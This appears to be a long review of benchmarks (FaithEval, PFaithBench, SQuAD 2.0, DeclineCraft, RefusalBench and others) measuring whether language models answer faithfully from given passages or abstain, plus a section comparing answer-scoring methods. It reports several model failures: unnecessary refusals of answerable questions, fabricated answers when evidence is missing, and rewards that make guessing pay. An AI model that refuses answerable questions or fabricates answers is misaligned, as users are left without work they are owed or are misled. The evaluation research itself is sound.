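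Abstention rates also varied by dataset. GPT-4o abstained on 81.2 percent of the unanswerable questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts, but on only 18.0 percent of those from SearchQA, which pairs questions with search results. No model abstained on more than 25 percent of the SearchQA questions. The models may have recalled the answers from training, or the edited search results may still have pointed to them. Recall cannot fully explain the low rates, because many answers in Natural Questions are also well known, and GPT-4o abstained on 72.8 percent of the unanswerable questions from that dataset.

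On the inconsistent contexts, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o averaged 89.35 percent, while three models in Microsoft's Phi-3 series averaged 5.8 percent. The cheaper GPT-4o-mini scored 57.0 percent, about the same as Llama 3.1 70B, the best model with downloadable weights.

Command R, a model from Cohere, answered 88 percent of the questions correctly when it saw only the rewritten passage and 81 percent when it saw only the original, so difficulty in reading the altered documents does not explain the low scores. When it saw both passages, it reported a conflict only 44.3 percent of the time.

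GPT-4o scored 96.3 percent on the counterfactual questions closed-book, when the true answer counted as correct. It scored 47.5 percent when it was given the false passages and the answer each passage supported counted as correct. Random guessing would score between 20 and 33 percent, depending on the number of options. GPT-4o knew nearly all the science, so it probably gave the true answer in many of the remaining cases, although the score alone does not show this.

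GPT-4o-mini, used as the checker, had accepted these passages as supporting the false answers, yet it ranked 16th out of 18 at answering from them. Checking a proposed answer is easier than choosing one, but the contrast suggests that the model could often identify the answer a passage supported and still gave a different one.

Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, came first on the counterfactual contexts and last on both of the other sets. This makes sense if it nearly always took an answer from the passage. That is correct when the passage is false and the prompt says to use only the passage, but wrong when the right reply is "unknown" or "conflict". A high counterfactual score is therefore weak evidence that a model will be faithful when the context has no answer or conflicting answers.

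### Are larger models more faithful?

Ming and colleagues conclude that larger models are not necessarily more faithful. This is true of the whole benchmark, but size had different effects on the three sets.

Larger models were usually more accurate when the context had no answer. Accuracy rose from 37.6 percent for the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to 47.9 percent for the version with 70 billion. It rose from 30.1 to 47.6 percent for the earlier Llama 3, and from 50.3 to 54.6 percent between the two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. Cohere's Command R+ was an exception, scoring slightly lower than Command R, which is about a third of its size.

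These gains hold only within a model family. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters abstained more reliably than Llama 3.1 with 70 billion, so how a developer trained a model mattered at least as much as its size.

The larger Llama models were also better at spotting conflicts, by about 19 points in both generations, though the larger Gemma model was slightly worse. On counterfactual contexts, the larger model usually did worse. Llama 3.1 8B ranked 6th and Llama 3.1 70B 15th, while Phi-3-mini ranked 1st and Phi-3-medium 9th. The larger Gemma and Cohere models each ranked one place above its smaller counterpart, but a difference that small may mean very little.

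One likely reason for the counterfactual result is that larger models have learned more science. Llama 3.1 70B came 4th in the closed-book test and the 8B version came 17th, so the false passages contradicted more of what the larger model had learned. Bi and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for GPT-4o's low score on ConFiQA.

But a model that can answer a question correctly from memory may still repeat a false answer from the passage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came 3rd in the closed-book test and 2nd on the counterfactual questions. Its average over the three sets implies that it gave the passage's answer to about 74 percent of the counterfactual questions, compared with 47.5 percent for GPT-4o, which scored about as well on the closed-book test. The two companies probably trained their models to treat instructions or documents differently.

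In 2024, larger models tended to be better at recognising when the context had no answer, but less likely to give an answer they had learned was false. It is therefore misleading to call larger models more or less faithful in general.

### How much the prompt and the scoring matter

A form of step-by-step prompting raised scores on both unanswerable and inconsistent contexts. The best score on unanswerable contexts was 71.8 percent, compared with 62.1 percent under the ordinary prompt.

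The reason for this gain is unclear. Step-by-step prompts usually have the model reason before it answers, but this one asked for a brief answer first and the reasoning afterwards, so the written reasoning could not help with the initial answer. It gave the model a chance to correct itself, but it also made replies longer. Because any reply that mentioned "unknown" counted as correct, a model could answer "carpooling", add that the 2009 figures were unknown, and still get credit.

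Ming and colleagues also compared strict scoring, which accepts only the word given in the instruction, with a lenient version. For unanswerable contexts, lenient scoring accepts phrases such as "no information" and "unclear", and any reply containing the word "not". It raised the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by less than one point, but raised Phi-3-medium's from 7.4 to 25.3 percent and Mistral 7B's from 29.0 to 39.5 percent.

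Some of the weaker models apparently detected that the answer was missing but did not use the required word. But lenient scoring would wrongly accept "It was not carpooling but transit" as an abstention. The true abstention rate for Phi-3-medium is probably between the two figures.

For inconsistent contexts, the lenient list includes phrases such as "contradictory" and "multiple answers", but using it barely changed the scores, so the Phi-3 models were not simply describing the conflict in other words. However, they could have listed both answers without comment, which neither scoring method would have counted.

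By default, each model chose the most probable next token. Allowing a little randomness improved scores very slightly, but the large gap between the closed-book and counterfactual results remained.

Finally, the researchers added the conflict instruction to questions with ordinary passages, where there was no conflict. Average accuracy fell from 90 to 85 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85 to 83 percent for GPT-4o. Claude's accuracy fell most, from 94 to 84 percent, on DROP, a dataset of questions that require reasoning over details in a passage. A few scores rose slightly.

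Ming and colleagues describe this as sycophancy, meaning that the model goes along with what the user seems to expect. The models may instead have taken the instruction literally and mistaken several names or numbers in an ordinary passage for "multiple answers". In either case, the instruction caused errors on good contexts, as the stricter prompt did in MisleadQA.

### What FaithEval can and cannot show

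FaithEval's instruction to say "unknown" makes scoring easy, but it also indicates to the model that the answer may be missing. People rarely include such an instruction when they ask questions about a document, so a model might abstain less often in ordinary use than it does on FaithEval.

The inconsistent contexts also differ from most real disagreements, because each pair of documents is nearly identical apart from the changed answer, whereas real sources differ in date, author and reliability. If an old web page and a new one give different prices, the best answer is probably the new price rather than "conflict". The researchers chose similar documents partly to keep the text coherent and partly because models may have seen the original datasets in training, and a model that relied on a memorised answer would overlook the new one.

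GPT-4o both wrote the passages and was tested on them, which would have inflated its scores if models perform better on their own writing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat it on all three sets, so there is little sign of a large advantage, but the design cannot rule out a small one.

The counterfactual set has the most serious limitation. Its questions are multiple choice, so a model cannot get credit for pointing out that the passage is false, and some developers may not want their models to do well on such a test. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe models they built at Thomson Reuters for legal, tax and journalistic work. They use FaithEval's unanswerable and inconsistent questions but leave out the counterfactual ones.

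Some newer models seem to accept false passages too readily. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) replaced the treatments in medical questions and evidence with made-up words, toxic substances and other substitutes. The frontier models it tested overwhelmingly accepted the altered evidence and gave confident answers without warnings. Its test materials differ too much from FaithEval's for a comparison to show a trend since 2024, but GPT-4o's reluctance to follow false passages may not be typical of current models.

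These differences between the three sets make a single FaithEval score hard to interpret, because two models with the same score could fail in different situations. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025), a platform for testing models, reports the percentage of all FaithEval questions that a model answers as expected. By that measure, GPT-4o's 2024 results come to about 67 percent, but it scored 93.2 percent on inconsistent contexts and 47.5 percent on counterfactual ones.

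The 2024 scores also can't be used to estimate how often the models of late 2026 make these mistakes. In April 2025, Bang and colleagues still recommended FaithEval as a test that leading models had not mastered, although many of them had error rates below 5 percent on a popular summarisation test. They warned that fixed public test sets tend to end up in training data. FaithEval's questions have been public since 2024, so a high score from a newer model would be more convincing if the model did equally well on newly written passages.

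## Can a model both answer when the context suffices and decline when it does not?

A good score on only answerable or only unanswerable questions does not show that a model can judge whether a passage contains the answer. A program that replied "unknown" to every question would get full marks on FaithEval's unanswerable contexts without making that judgment, and a model that never abstained could do just as well on answerable questions.

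*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, a dataset that combines answerable and unanswerable questions. Crowdworkers read Wikipedia paragraphs and wrote more than 50,000 questions that the paragraphs do not answer. Each paragraph had to contain something that looked like an answer. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty. The paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting whales without naming it, but does name the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. About half the test questions have no answer, so a system that always abstained would score 48.9 out of 100. The best system tested in the paper scored 66.3, and people scored 89.5.

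SQuAD 2.0 uses different questions for the answerable and unanswerable cases, so a model might learn how crowdworkers tend to phrase unanswerable questions and abstain because of the phrasing. An evaluator can rule this out by asking the same question twice, once with the evidence and once without it.

### One question, two contexts

Zhang and colleagues took this approach in PFaithBench. One of their questions is what year Massachusetts first required children to be educated in schools. The sufficient context says that people have debated private schooling "since the beginnings of compulsory education in Massachusetts in 1852". The insufficient context is the same paragraph without the words "in Massachusetts in 1852".

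The benchmark has 3,344 such pairs in four subsets:

| Subset | Pairs | Source of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 1,000 | HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, which require facts from several passages |
| Single-hop | 762 | SQuAD, which requires one passage |
| Original | 791 | ConFiQA, with its true passages |
| Counterfactual | 791 | ConFiQA, with its false passages |

For the multi-hop questions, the researchers swapped one of the necessary passages for an irrelevant one. For the other questions, a language model rewrote the passage to remove the evidence while changing little else. Two postgraduate students checked the rewritten passages and rejected more than a fifth of them.

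The prompt tells the model to use only the context, warns that the context may not be enough, and asks for "I don't know" in that case. A judge model then compares each reply with the reference answer and labels it correct (C), wrong (W) or an abstention (IDK). Write *y*⁺ for the label when the context is sufficient and *y*⁻ for the label when it is insufficient. Suppose that a model replies to ten pairs as follows (the counts are invented):

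| Number of pairs | Reply with the evidence | Reply without the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | correct | "I don't know" |
| 1 | wrong | "I don't know" |
| 1 | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |
| 2 | correct | correct |
| 1 | correct | wrong |
| 1 | wrong | wrong |

The scores are shares of the pairs, written here as probabilities:

| Score | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer accuracy (AnsAcc) | P(*y*⁺ = C) | 7/10 |
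| Over-abstention (OverAbs) | P(*y*⁺ = IDK) | 1/10 |
| Abstention accuracy (AbsAcc) | P(*y*⁻ = IDK) | 6/10 |
| Over-answering (OverAns) | P(*y*⁻ = C or W) | 4/10 |
| Leakage | P(*y*⁻ = C) | 2/10 |
| Decision faithfulness accuracy (DFAcc) | P(*y*⁺ = C or W, and *y*⁻ = IDK) | 5/10 |
| Strict faithfulness accuracy (SFAcc) | P(*y*⁺ = C, and *y*⁻ = IDK) | 4/10 |

Leakage counts replies that match the reference answer even though the context no longer supports that answer. Zhang and colleagues take these as a sign that the model used its parametric knowledge, though some will be lucky guesses.

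The last two scores require the right behaviour on both halves of a pair. DFAcc requires only that the model answer when the context suffices and abstain when it does not, while SFAcc also requires the answer to be correct. A model that always answers or always abstains gets zero on both.

SFAcc cannot exceed the lower of answer accuracy and abstention accuracy. If a model answers 7 of ten questions correctly when the context suffices and correctly abstains on 6 of the same ten when it does not, SFAcc could be anywhere from 3/10 to 6/10, depending on how many questions the model handles correctly in both cases.

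### Most models answer too often

Zhang and colleagues tested 39 open-weight models released up to April 2026, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The count treats a model with its thinking mode on and the same model with it off as two, so there are 27 distinct models. (In thinking mode, a model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it replies.)

They report that 35 of the 39 models over-answer substantially more than they over-abstain, although the averages in their results table show a higher rate of over-answering for only 34. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, answered 29.2 percent of the questions with insufficient context and declined 9.8 percent of those with sufficient context. The clearest exception was Olmo 3 7B, which answered 12.2 percent of the questions with insufficient context and declined 48.4 percent of those with sufficient context.

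All the models showed some leakage, and in most families the larger models showed more. One question was about the singer Camila Cabello's native language. Given a counterfactual passage that said it was Catalan, Llama 3.3 70B answered "Catalan", as instructed, although its reasoning described this as odd for someone born in Havana. When the sentence about her language was missing, the model answered "Spanish" on the grounds that Spanish is the official language of Cuba.

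The passage does not entail that answer, since a person born in Havana could have another native language. But many users would accept the inference, and it counts toward the over-answering rate just as a fabricated date does. The rate therefore measures how well a model follows a strict instruction, and will overstate how often it gives misleading answers.

Leakage depends on how willing a model is to answer as well as on what it knows. In an experiment described below, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 52.8 percent of the multi-hop questions with a passage missing when it had been trained only on answerable questions, and 10.4 percent when it had been trained on an equal mix of answerable and unanswerable ones. The second version presumably still knew the facts but declined to use them.

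The counterfactual passages lowered answer accuracy sharply, as they did in ConFiQA itself. With thinking off, Qwen3.6-27B gave the reference answer to 88.4 percent of the ConFiQA questions when the passage was true and 47.4 percent when it was false. Its DFAcc was similar on the two subsets (71.4 and 67.3 percent), so it recognised that an answer was present about equally well in both. When the passage was false, however, it often gave a different answer from the one in the passage.

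### Does thinking help?

Longer reasoning might be expected to help a model notice that a fact is missing. In PFaithBench it usually did the opposite:

| Model | Thinking | Answer accuracy | Abstention accuracy | SFAcc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | off | 78.5% | 72.2% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | on | 81.4% | 43.4% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | off | 78.8% | 69.6% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | on | 77.6% | 46.5% | 34.6% |
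| Qwen3.5-9B | off | 79.5% | 67.9% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | on | 78.4% | 82.7% | 64.4% |

Thinking raised Qwen3.6-27B's answer accuracy by three points but lowered its abstention accuracy by almost 29 points. Abstention accuracy also fell with thinking for ten of the twelve models that ran both with and without it.

Qwen3.5-9B is the main exception. With thinking on, it had the highest SFAcc of all 39 entries. Qwen3.5-2B also improved slightly. The 4- and 27-billion-parameter models in the same series got much worse at abstaining, and it is unclear why the 9-billion-parameter model differed so much from them. The prompt asked every model to reason step by step when it could answer and to explain briefly when it could not, so this is not a comparison between reasoning and no reasoning.

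One possible explanation is that a model detects that information is missing but continues reasoning to an answer, as Llama 3.3 70B did with Cabello's birthplace. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes this pattern in reasoning models, which may detect that a question leaves out necessary information and still give a definite answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved both detection and abstention, but a gap between the two remained.

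Zhang and colleagues observe that SFAcc is lower than either separate accuracy, and suggest that good separate scores may not translate into good paired behaviour. Part of the gap is arithmetic, because if success on the two halves of a pair were unrelated, SFAcc would equal answer accuracy times abstention accuracy. Multiplying the two within each subset and averaging gives 56.2 percent for Qwen3.6-27B with thinking off and 34.8 percent with it on, close to the actual 55.2 and 33.8 percent. The joint score therefore adds little to the two separate ones for this model. The main benefit of the pairs is that both accuracies are measured on the same questions, so a gap between them cannot come from different questions.

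### Rewards for guessing

Zhang and colleagues suggest that training may cause the bias towards answering. Developers often train models with reinforcement learning on problems that have a checkable answer, and reward only correct final answers. Abstaining then scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. If a correct answer scores one point, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average, so guessing scores higher than abstaining however small *p* is. If a wrong answer lost one point instead, guessing would score *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, which is higher than abstaining only when *p* is above one half.

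Part of their training study supports this. They trained models only on answerable questions and penalized wrong answers and abstentions equally. Llama 3.1 8B then answered about 97 percent of the ConFiQA questions whose evidence was missing, up from about 46 percent. Qwen3 4B's average over-answering rate across the four subsets rose from 27 to 47 percent. These results show that such rewards can produce the bias, but not that they did so in the released models, which went through many other stages of training.

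### Models that learn to recognise the dataset

The obvious remedy is to train on unanswerable questions too. Zhang and colleagues did this with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to each prompt, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. When the context was sufficient, a correct answer scored 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1. When it was insufficient, an abstention scored 1 and any answer −1.

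They varied where the examples came from. In one version, every sufficient context came from the multi-hop datasets and every insufficient one from SQuAD. In another, the sources were swapped. In the last, the model saw both a sufficient and an insufficient context for each question, and the questions came from both sources. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training examples | Multi-hop: over-answering | Multi-hop: over-abstention | Single-hop: over-answering | Single-hop: over-abstention |
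|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.6% | 6.5% | 45.4% | 6.0% |
| Multi-hop sufficient, SQuAD insufficient | 63.4% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 61.7% |
| SQuAD sufficient, multi-hop insufficient | 3.3% | 95.6% | 83.2% | 1.1% |
| Both contexts for each question | 18.1% | 10.6% | 13.7% | 7.7% |

When trained on mismatched sources, the model largely learned which dataset called for an answer. SQuAD contexts have one passage and multi-hop contexts have several, so the two are easy to tell apart without checking for evidence. The effect was weaker in Qwen3 4B, which over-abstained on 26.5 percent of single-hop questions after the first kind of mismatched training.

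An evaluation with the same flaw would not have revealed the problem. If it had paired answerable multi-hop questions with unanswerable SQuAD questions, the model in the second row would have scored 81.8 percent on the multi-hop questions and 98.6 percent on the SQuAD questions, and looked excellent at both answering and abstaining.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of answerable training examples and found that SFAcc was generally best near an even split. Training only on unanswerable examples reduced it to zero, because the models stopped giving correct answers. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) gives a reason why abstention can come to dominate.

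When the context is insufficient, the model earns its reward just by abstaining, but when the context is sufficient, it must both accept the evidence and answer correctly. The remedy in that paper is to mix irrelevant text into some of the sufficient contexts, so that the model also practises answering from noisy evidence.

### Passages from a real search

PFaithBench creates insufficient contexts deliberately, but search engines also return many of them. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorted retrieved passages by whether they contain enough to answer the question, then compared how models behaved in each case.

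They call a context sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from the information in it. In the notation used earlier, this means roughly that *C* entails *s(q, a)* for some answer *a*. Testing faithfulness means checking whether the context supports a particular answer, whereas testing sufficiency means checking whether it supports any plausible answer, so an evaluator can test sufficiency without a reference answer and before the model has replied.

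The sentence "Ali lives in Paris" alone is insufficient context for answering which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend.

A context that states a false answer also counts as sufficient, so a model can pass this test and still mislead the user. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave small models the same questions with missing and with misleading evidence. The models abstained reliably when the evidence was missing, but when one of the retrieved passages supported a wrong answer, they answered 41.6 percent of the questions despite an explicit instruction about abstaining. Of those answers, 63 percent repeated the planted error.

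Joren and colleagues labeled contexts in bulk using Gemini 1.5 Pro with one worked example in the prompt. Its labels matched human labels on 93 percent of 115 difficult cases, compared with 81 percent for labels based on searching the context for the reference answer.

By this measure, the context was sufficient for 77.4 percent of FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, each paired with hand-picked web pages. It was sufficient for 44.6 percent of MuSiQue, a multi-hop dataset that supplies its own passages. A benchmark that counts every abstention on such data as an error will often penalise a model for being faithful.

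The next table shows how four models from 2024 replied to the 115 human-labeled questions, of which 63 had sufficient context and 52 did not.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
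| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

All four models abstained much more often when the context was insufficient, so they were responding to the evidence to some extent. But they still answered between 38 and 50 percent of those questions. With only 52 questions, one reply changes a percentage by about two points, and small differences between the models therefore mean little.

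Joren and colleagues count a correct answer as a success even when the context is insufficient, because they want a model to combine the context with what it already knows. Zhang and colleagues would count the same answer as over-answering and leakage. GPT-4o went wrong on 15.4 percent of the insufficient contexts by Joren and colleagues' standard, and on 38.5 percent by Zhang and colleagues' standard.

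On the larger datasets, the models were often right without sufficient evidence. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 49.5 percent of MuSiQue questions correctly when the context was insufficient, compared with 83.4 percent when it was sufficient. Joren and colleagues think that recall from training explains most of these successes. Others came from yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right half the time, and from contexts that supplied the one necessary fact the model didn't already know. A system that blocked every answer from an insufficient context would lose all of these correct answers.

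They therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of the probability that its answer was right, and had the system abstain when the combined score fell below a threshold. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by up to 10 percentage points compared with using that estimate alone, though in some cases it made no difference. The operator can set the threshold high for medical questions and lower where a wrong answer does less harm.

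Fine-tuning worked less well. The researchers trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 MuSiQue questions, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 cases where the context was insufficient. After training, the model abstained on 2.2 percent of test questions, down from 11.8 percent, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4 to 74.8 percent. The other 1,600 examples still trained it to answer, and many of them probably had insufficient context too.

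### Closed models and the trade-off

PFaithBench includes only open-weight models, so evidence about closed models comes from other tests. *SAGE-QA* (2026) tested Claude and Gemini models on 10,000 SQuAD 2.0 questions. Claude answered 8.5 percent of the unanswerable questions and Gemini answered 11.3 percent, while open-weight models without extra training answered 28.9 to 51.1 percent.

Some of the remaining errors may be labeling mistakes, since Rajpurkar and colleagues found that 7 of 100 supposedly unanswerable questions did have an answer. Models may also have trained on SQuAD 2.0, which has been public since 2018. Even so, the comparison shows that a single score can hide the trade-off between answering and declining. Gemini matched the reference answer on 283 more answerable questions than Claude but answered 138 more unanswerable ones, and it scored 1.45 percentage points higher overall.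 Someone who considers a fabricated answer worse than a missed one might prefer Claude.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) avoids old test questions by using the video game *Minecraft*, which keeps gaining new features. Its system retrieves passages from a March 2025 copy of the game's wiki. Of the 1,000 questions, 300 concern details of features that the wiki documented only later, such as how many armor points copper horse armor provides. Models may also use their own knowledge, but neither that nor the passages should be enough to answer these 300 questions.

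The researchers count an abstention as correct only if the model admits that knowledge is missing. One model replied that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game" and so provides 0 points. They count this reply as a failure, called a premise denial, because the passages show only that the item was missing from an old copy of the wiki.

| Model | Attempted the answerable questions | Admitted not knowing on the unanswerable ones |
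|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 78.7% | 87.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B, thinking off | 95.7% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.1% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.6% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, thinking off | 99.0% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.6% | 33.0% |

The closed models here are small, inexpensive ones, so their scores are weak evidence about the most capable systems of late 2026. The results do show that models differ in how well they judge when to answer, as well as in how cautious they are. Gemma 4 31B attempted slightly more answerable questions than Gemini 3 Flash and also abstained correctly more often, although helping to check the questions may have given it an advantage. Neither model size nor release date was significantly associated with correct abstention.

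Thinking had mixed effects when the models had retrieved passages. It raised Qwen3 8B's correct abstentions from 35.0 to 63.4 percent, but in PFaithBench it lowered the same model's abstention accuracy from 81.6 to 58.8 percent. The harm Zhang and colleagues found may depend on the kind of question, the prompt or the treatment of premise denials.

The two studies of retrieved passages also seem to disagree about whether retrieval makes models overconfident, but they measured abstention on different sets of questions. Joren and colleagues included all questions and found that Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every one without passages and on only 18.6 percent with them. They see this as a sign that any context makes a model more confident, but a model should abstain less when the passages supply the answer. Thakur and colleagues included only unanswerable questions and found that retrieval raised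 correct abstentions from 17.1 to 56.4 percent on average. Letting the model request further searches barely improved its accuracy on answerable questions and lowered correct abstentions to 46.4 percent. More text on the same topic gives a model more material for a plausible wrong answer.

The prompt can greatly change how often a model answers or declines. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) introduced defects into passages and questions that leading models had handled correctly. Only the slight defects left a question answerable. GPT-4o failed to refuse just 4.3 percent of the unanswerable questions, but it also refused more than 60 percent of the answerable ones. On FaithEval, by contrast, it had answered too often. The RefusalBench prompt offers a list of refusal codes, which may encourage refusals. When Thakur and colleagues tried that prompt on their own questions,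 models declined many that they could have answered.

Across the models in RefusalBench, the rates of unnecessary and missed refusals had a correlation of −0.78, so models that made fewer errors of one kind tended to make more of the other. No model exceeded 80 percent on both answering and refusing. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) likewise found that Claude Sonnet 4 was good at declining when evidence was missing but also tended to decline answerable questions.

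It is less clear whether training can improve both answering and declining at once. Thakur and colleagues tested three small models that other researchers had trained to abstain. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, correctly abstained on 89.3 percent of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7 percent for its base model, but it attempted only 43.6 percent of the answerable ones. All three models abstained more often after training but were no better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

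Training on paired contexts did better in PFaithBench. On ConFiQA's true passages, which were not in the training data, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's abstention accuracy from 54.1 to 89.0 percent and its answer accuracy from 84.5 to 85.8 percent. However, the same rewriting method produced the insufficient contexts in both the SQuAD training data and this test, so the model may have learned to detect traces of the rewriting rather than missing evidence. Testing it on passages from a real search would show which it had learned.

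## How is a short answer scored, and how far can the score be trusted?

The benchmarks described so far score answers in different ways. For example, Ming and colleagues searched each reply for the reference answer, while Zhang and colleagues had a judge model compare the reply with the reference answer. The same reply can get full marks under one method and no marks under another.

Suppose the passage is "The capital of Australia is Melbourne", the question asks for the capital, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". One model answers "Melbourne", and another answers "The capital of Australia is Melbourne." A third answers "The capital of Australia is Melbourne, founded in 1835." The third reply is unfaithful because the passage does not mention the date, even though the date is correct. The table lists the main scoring methods, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

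| Method | What it checks | Bare name | Sentence | Sentence with date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Is the reply identical to the reference? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Token F1 | How many words do the reply and the reference share? | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Inclusion | Does the reply contain the reference? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| K-Precision | What share of the reply's words are in the passage? | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
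| Entailment model, given the passage | Does the passage entail the question and reply together? | pass | pass | fail |
| Judge model, given the reference | Does the reply agree with the reference? | pass | pass | pass |
| Judge model, given the passage | Does the passage support the whole reply? | pass | pass | fail |

The last three rows assume that the entailment or judge model makes no mistakes.

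### Matching the reference answer

Exact match scores a reply 1 if it is identical to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Software usually ignores differences in punctuation, spacing and capitalization, as in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026), which used exact match as a training reward. The method rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects many right ones. In an example from *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a model was asked how many field goals a report of an American football game mentions. It replied "Two field goals between 25 and 40 yards were made", which exact match scores 0 because the reference answer is "2".

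Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If *Y* is the collection of words in the reply and *Y*\* the words in the reference answer, then:

*P* = |*Y* ∩ *Y*\*| / |*Y*|

*R* = |*Y* ∩ *Y*\*| / |*Y*\*|

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Precision, *P*, is the share of the reply's words that are in the reference. Recall, *R*, is the share of the reference's words that are in the reply. "The capital of Australia is Melbourne" has six words, one of which is in the reference, so *P* is 1/6, *R* is 1 and F1 is 2/7, or 0.29.

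Extra explanation lowers F1 even when the key answer is right. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) gives a case in which a correct reply ranked below a wrong one whose wording was closer to the reference. This happens easily with dates. If the question is when George Harrison was born and the reference is "25 February 1943", the wrong answer "25 February 1944" shares two of its three words with the reference and scores 0.67, while the correct answer "He was born on 25 February 1943" scores 0.60.

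Inclusion counts a reply as right if it contains the reference answer. It accepts full sentences but ignores everything else in the reply. "The capital is Canberra, not Melbourne" passes, although it contradicts the passage. A reply that lists several cities is more likely to contain the right one, so the method favours longer replies. Very short reference answers can also match by accident. The field-goal reply passes only because "25" contains the character "2", and "Seven field goals between 25 and 40 yards were made" would pass too. Matching whole words instead would reject both replies, including the correct one.

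All of these methods measure correctness. A match is evidence of faithfulness only if the reference answer follows from the context alone. With the Melbourne passage, a reply that matches "Melbourne" is probably faithful. But if the passage is about wildlife and the reference answer is "Canberra", a model can get full marks for an unfaithful answer.

A mismatch with the reference answer is evidence of unfaithfulness only if the context supports no other answer. Some questions in Natural Questions ask for a list, such as the states in the north-eastern United States, but have a separate reference answer for each item. A model that replies "Vermont and Maine" fails exact match even if the passage names both.

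### Looking for the reply's words in the passage

K-Precision compares the reply with the passage and needs no reference answer. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* introduced it, with the "K" standing for the knowledge supplied to the model. If *K* is the collection of words in the passage:

K-Precision = |*Y* ∩ *K*| / |*Y*|

The sentence with the date has nine words, and six of them are in the passage, so it scores 0.67. Of the word-counting methods in the table, only K-Precision gives the plain sentence full marks and still penalises the unsupported date.

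K-Precision works less well on very short answers. When the answer is a single word, it only checks whether the passage contains that word, with the weaknesses described earlier. "Australia" would score 1.00 as the answer to what the capital of Australia is. K-Precision can detect when a model answers "Canberra" from memory, but not when it picks the wrong name from the passage.

K-Precision also doesn't measure how the words fit together. "The capital of Australia is not Melbourne" scores 0.86, because only "not" is missing from the passage. A model could get a perfect score by copying the whole passage, as the paper acknowledges.

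### Entailment models

An entailment model is a classifier that estimates the probability that one text entails another. Evaluators can use it to check directly whether a passage supports an answer, as Bohnet and colleagues did, by testing whether the passage entails the question and answer taken together.

Balamurali and Cheng (2025), in *Revisiting NLI*, used an entailment model to compare replies with reference answers. One text contains the question and the model's reply, and the other contains the question and the reference. The classifier estimates the probability *E* that the first entails the second. They then combined this with an inclusion check, *m*, which is 1 if the reply contains the reference and 0 otherwise:

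*z* = *w*₁*E* + *w*₂*m*

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

Logistic regression fits the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ to labeled examples. The reply counts as correct if the resulting probability is at least 0.5.

The researchers tested this on 3,000 replies that people had labeled. The entailment model agreed with the human label 83.6 percent of the time on its own and 84.5 percent with the inclusion check. GPT-4o, which is several orders of magnitude larger, also agreed 83.6 percent of the time when used as a judge. The paper's abstract gives 89.9 percent, but its results table has these lower figures. Token F1 agreed only 28.5 percent of the time, because many of the replies were long.

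The result of an entailment test depends on its direction. "The capital of Australia is Melbourne, founded in 1835" passes Balamurali and Cheng's test because it entails that the capital is Melbourne, even though the passage doesn't support the date. To test faithfulness, an evaluator has to check instead whether the passage entails the reply, and this reply would fail because of the date.

### Judge models

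A judge model scores correctness from a prompt containing the question, the reference answer and the reply, but it needs the passage to score faithfulness. Rentschler and Roberts used this question: "Is the answer supported by the context, regardless of whether it seems factually correct?"

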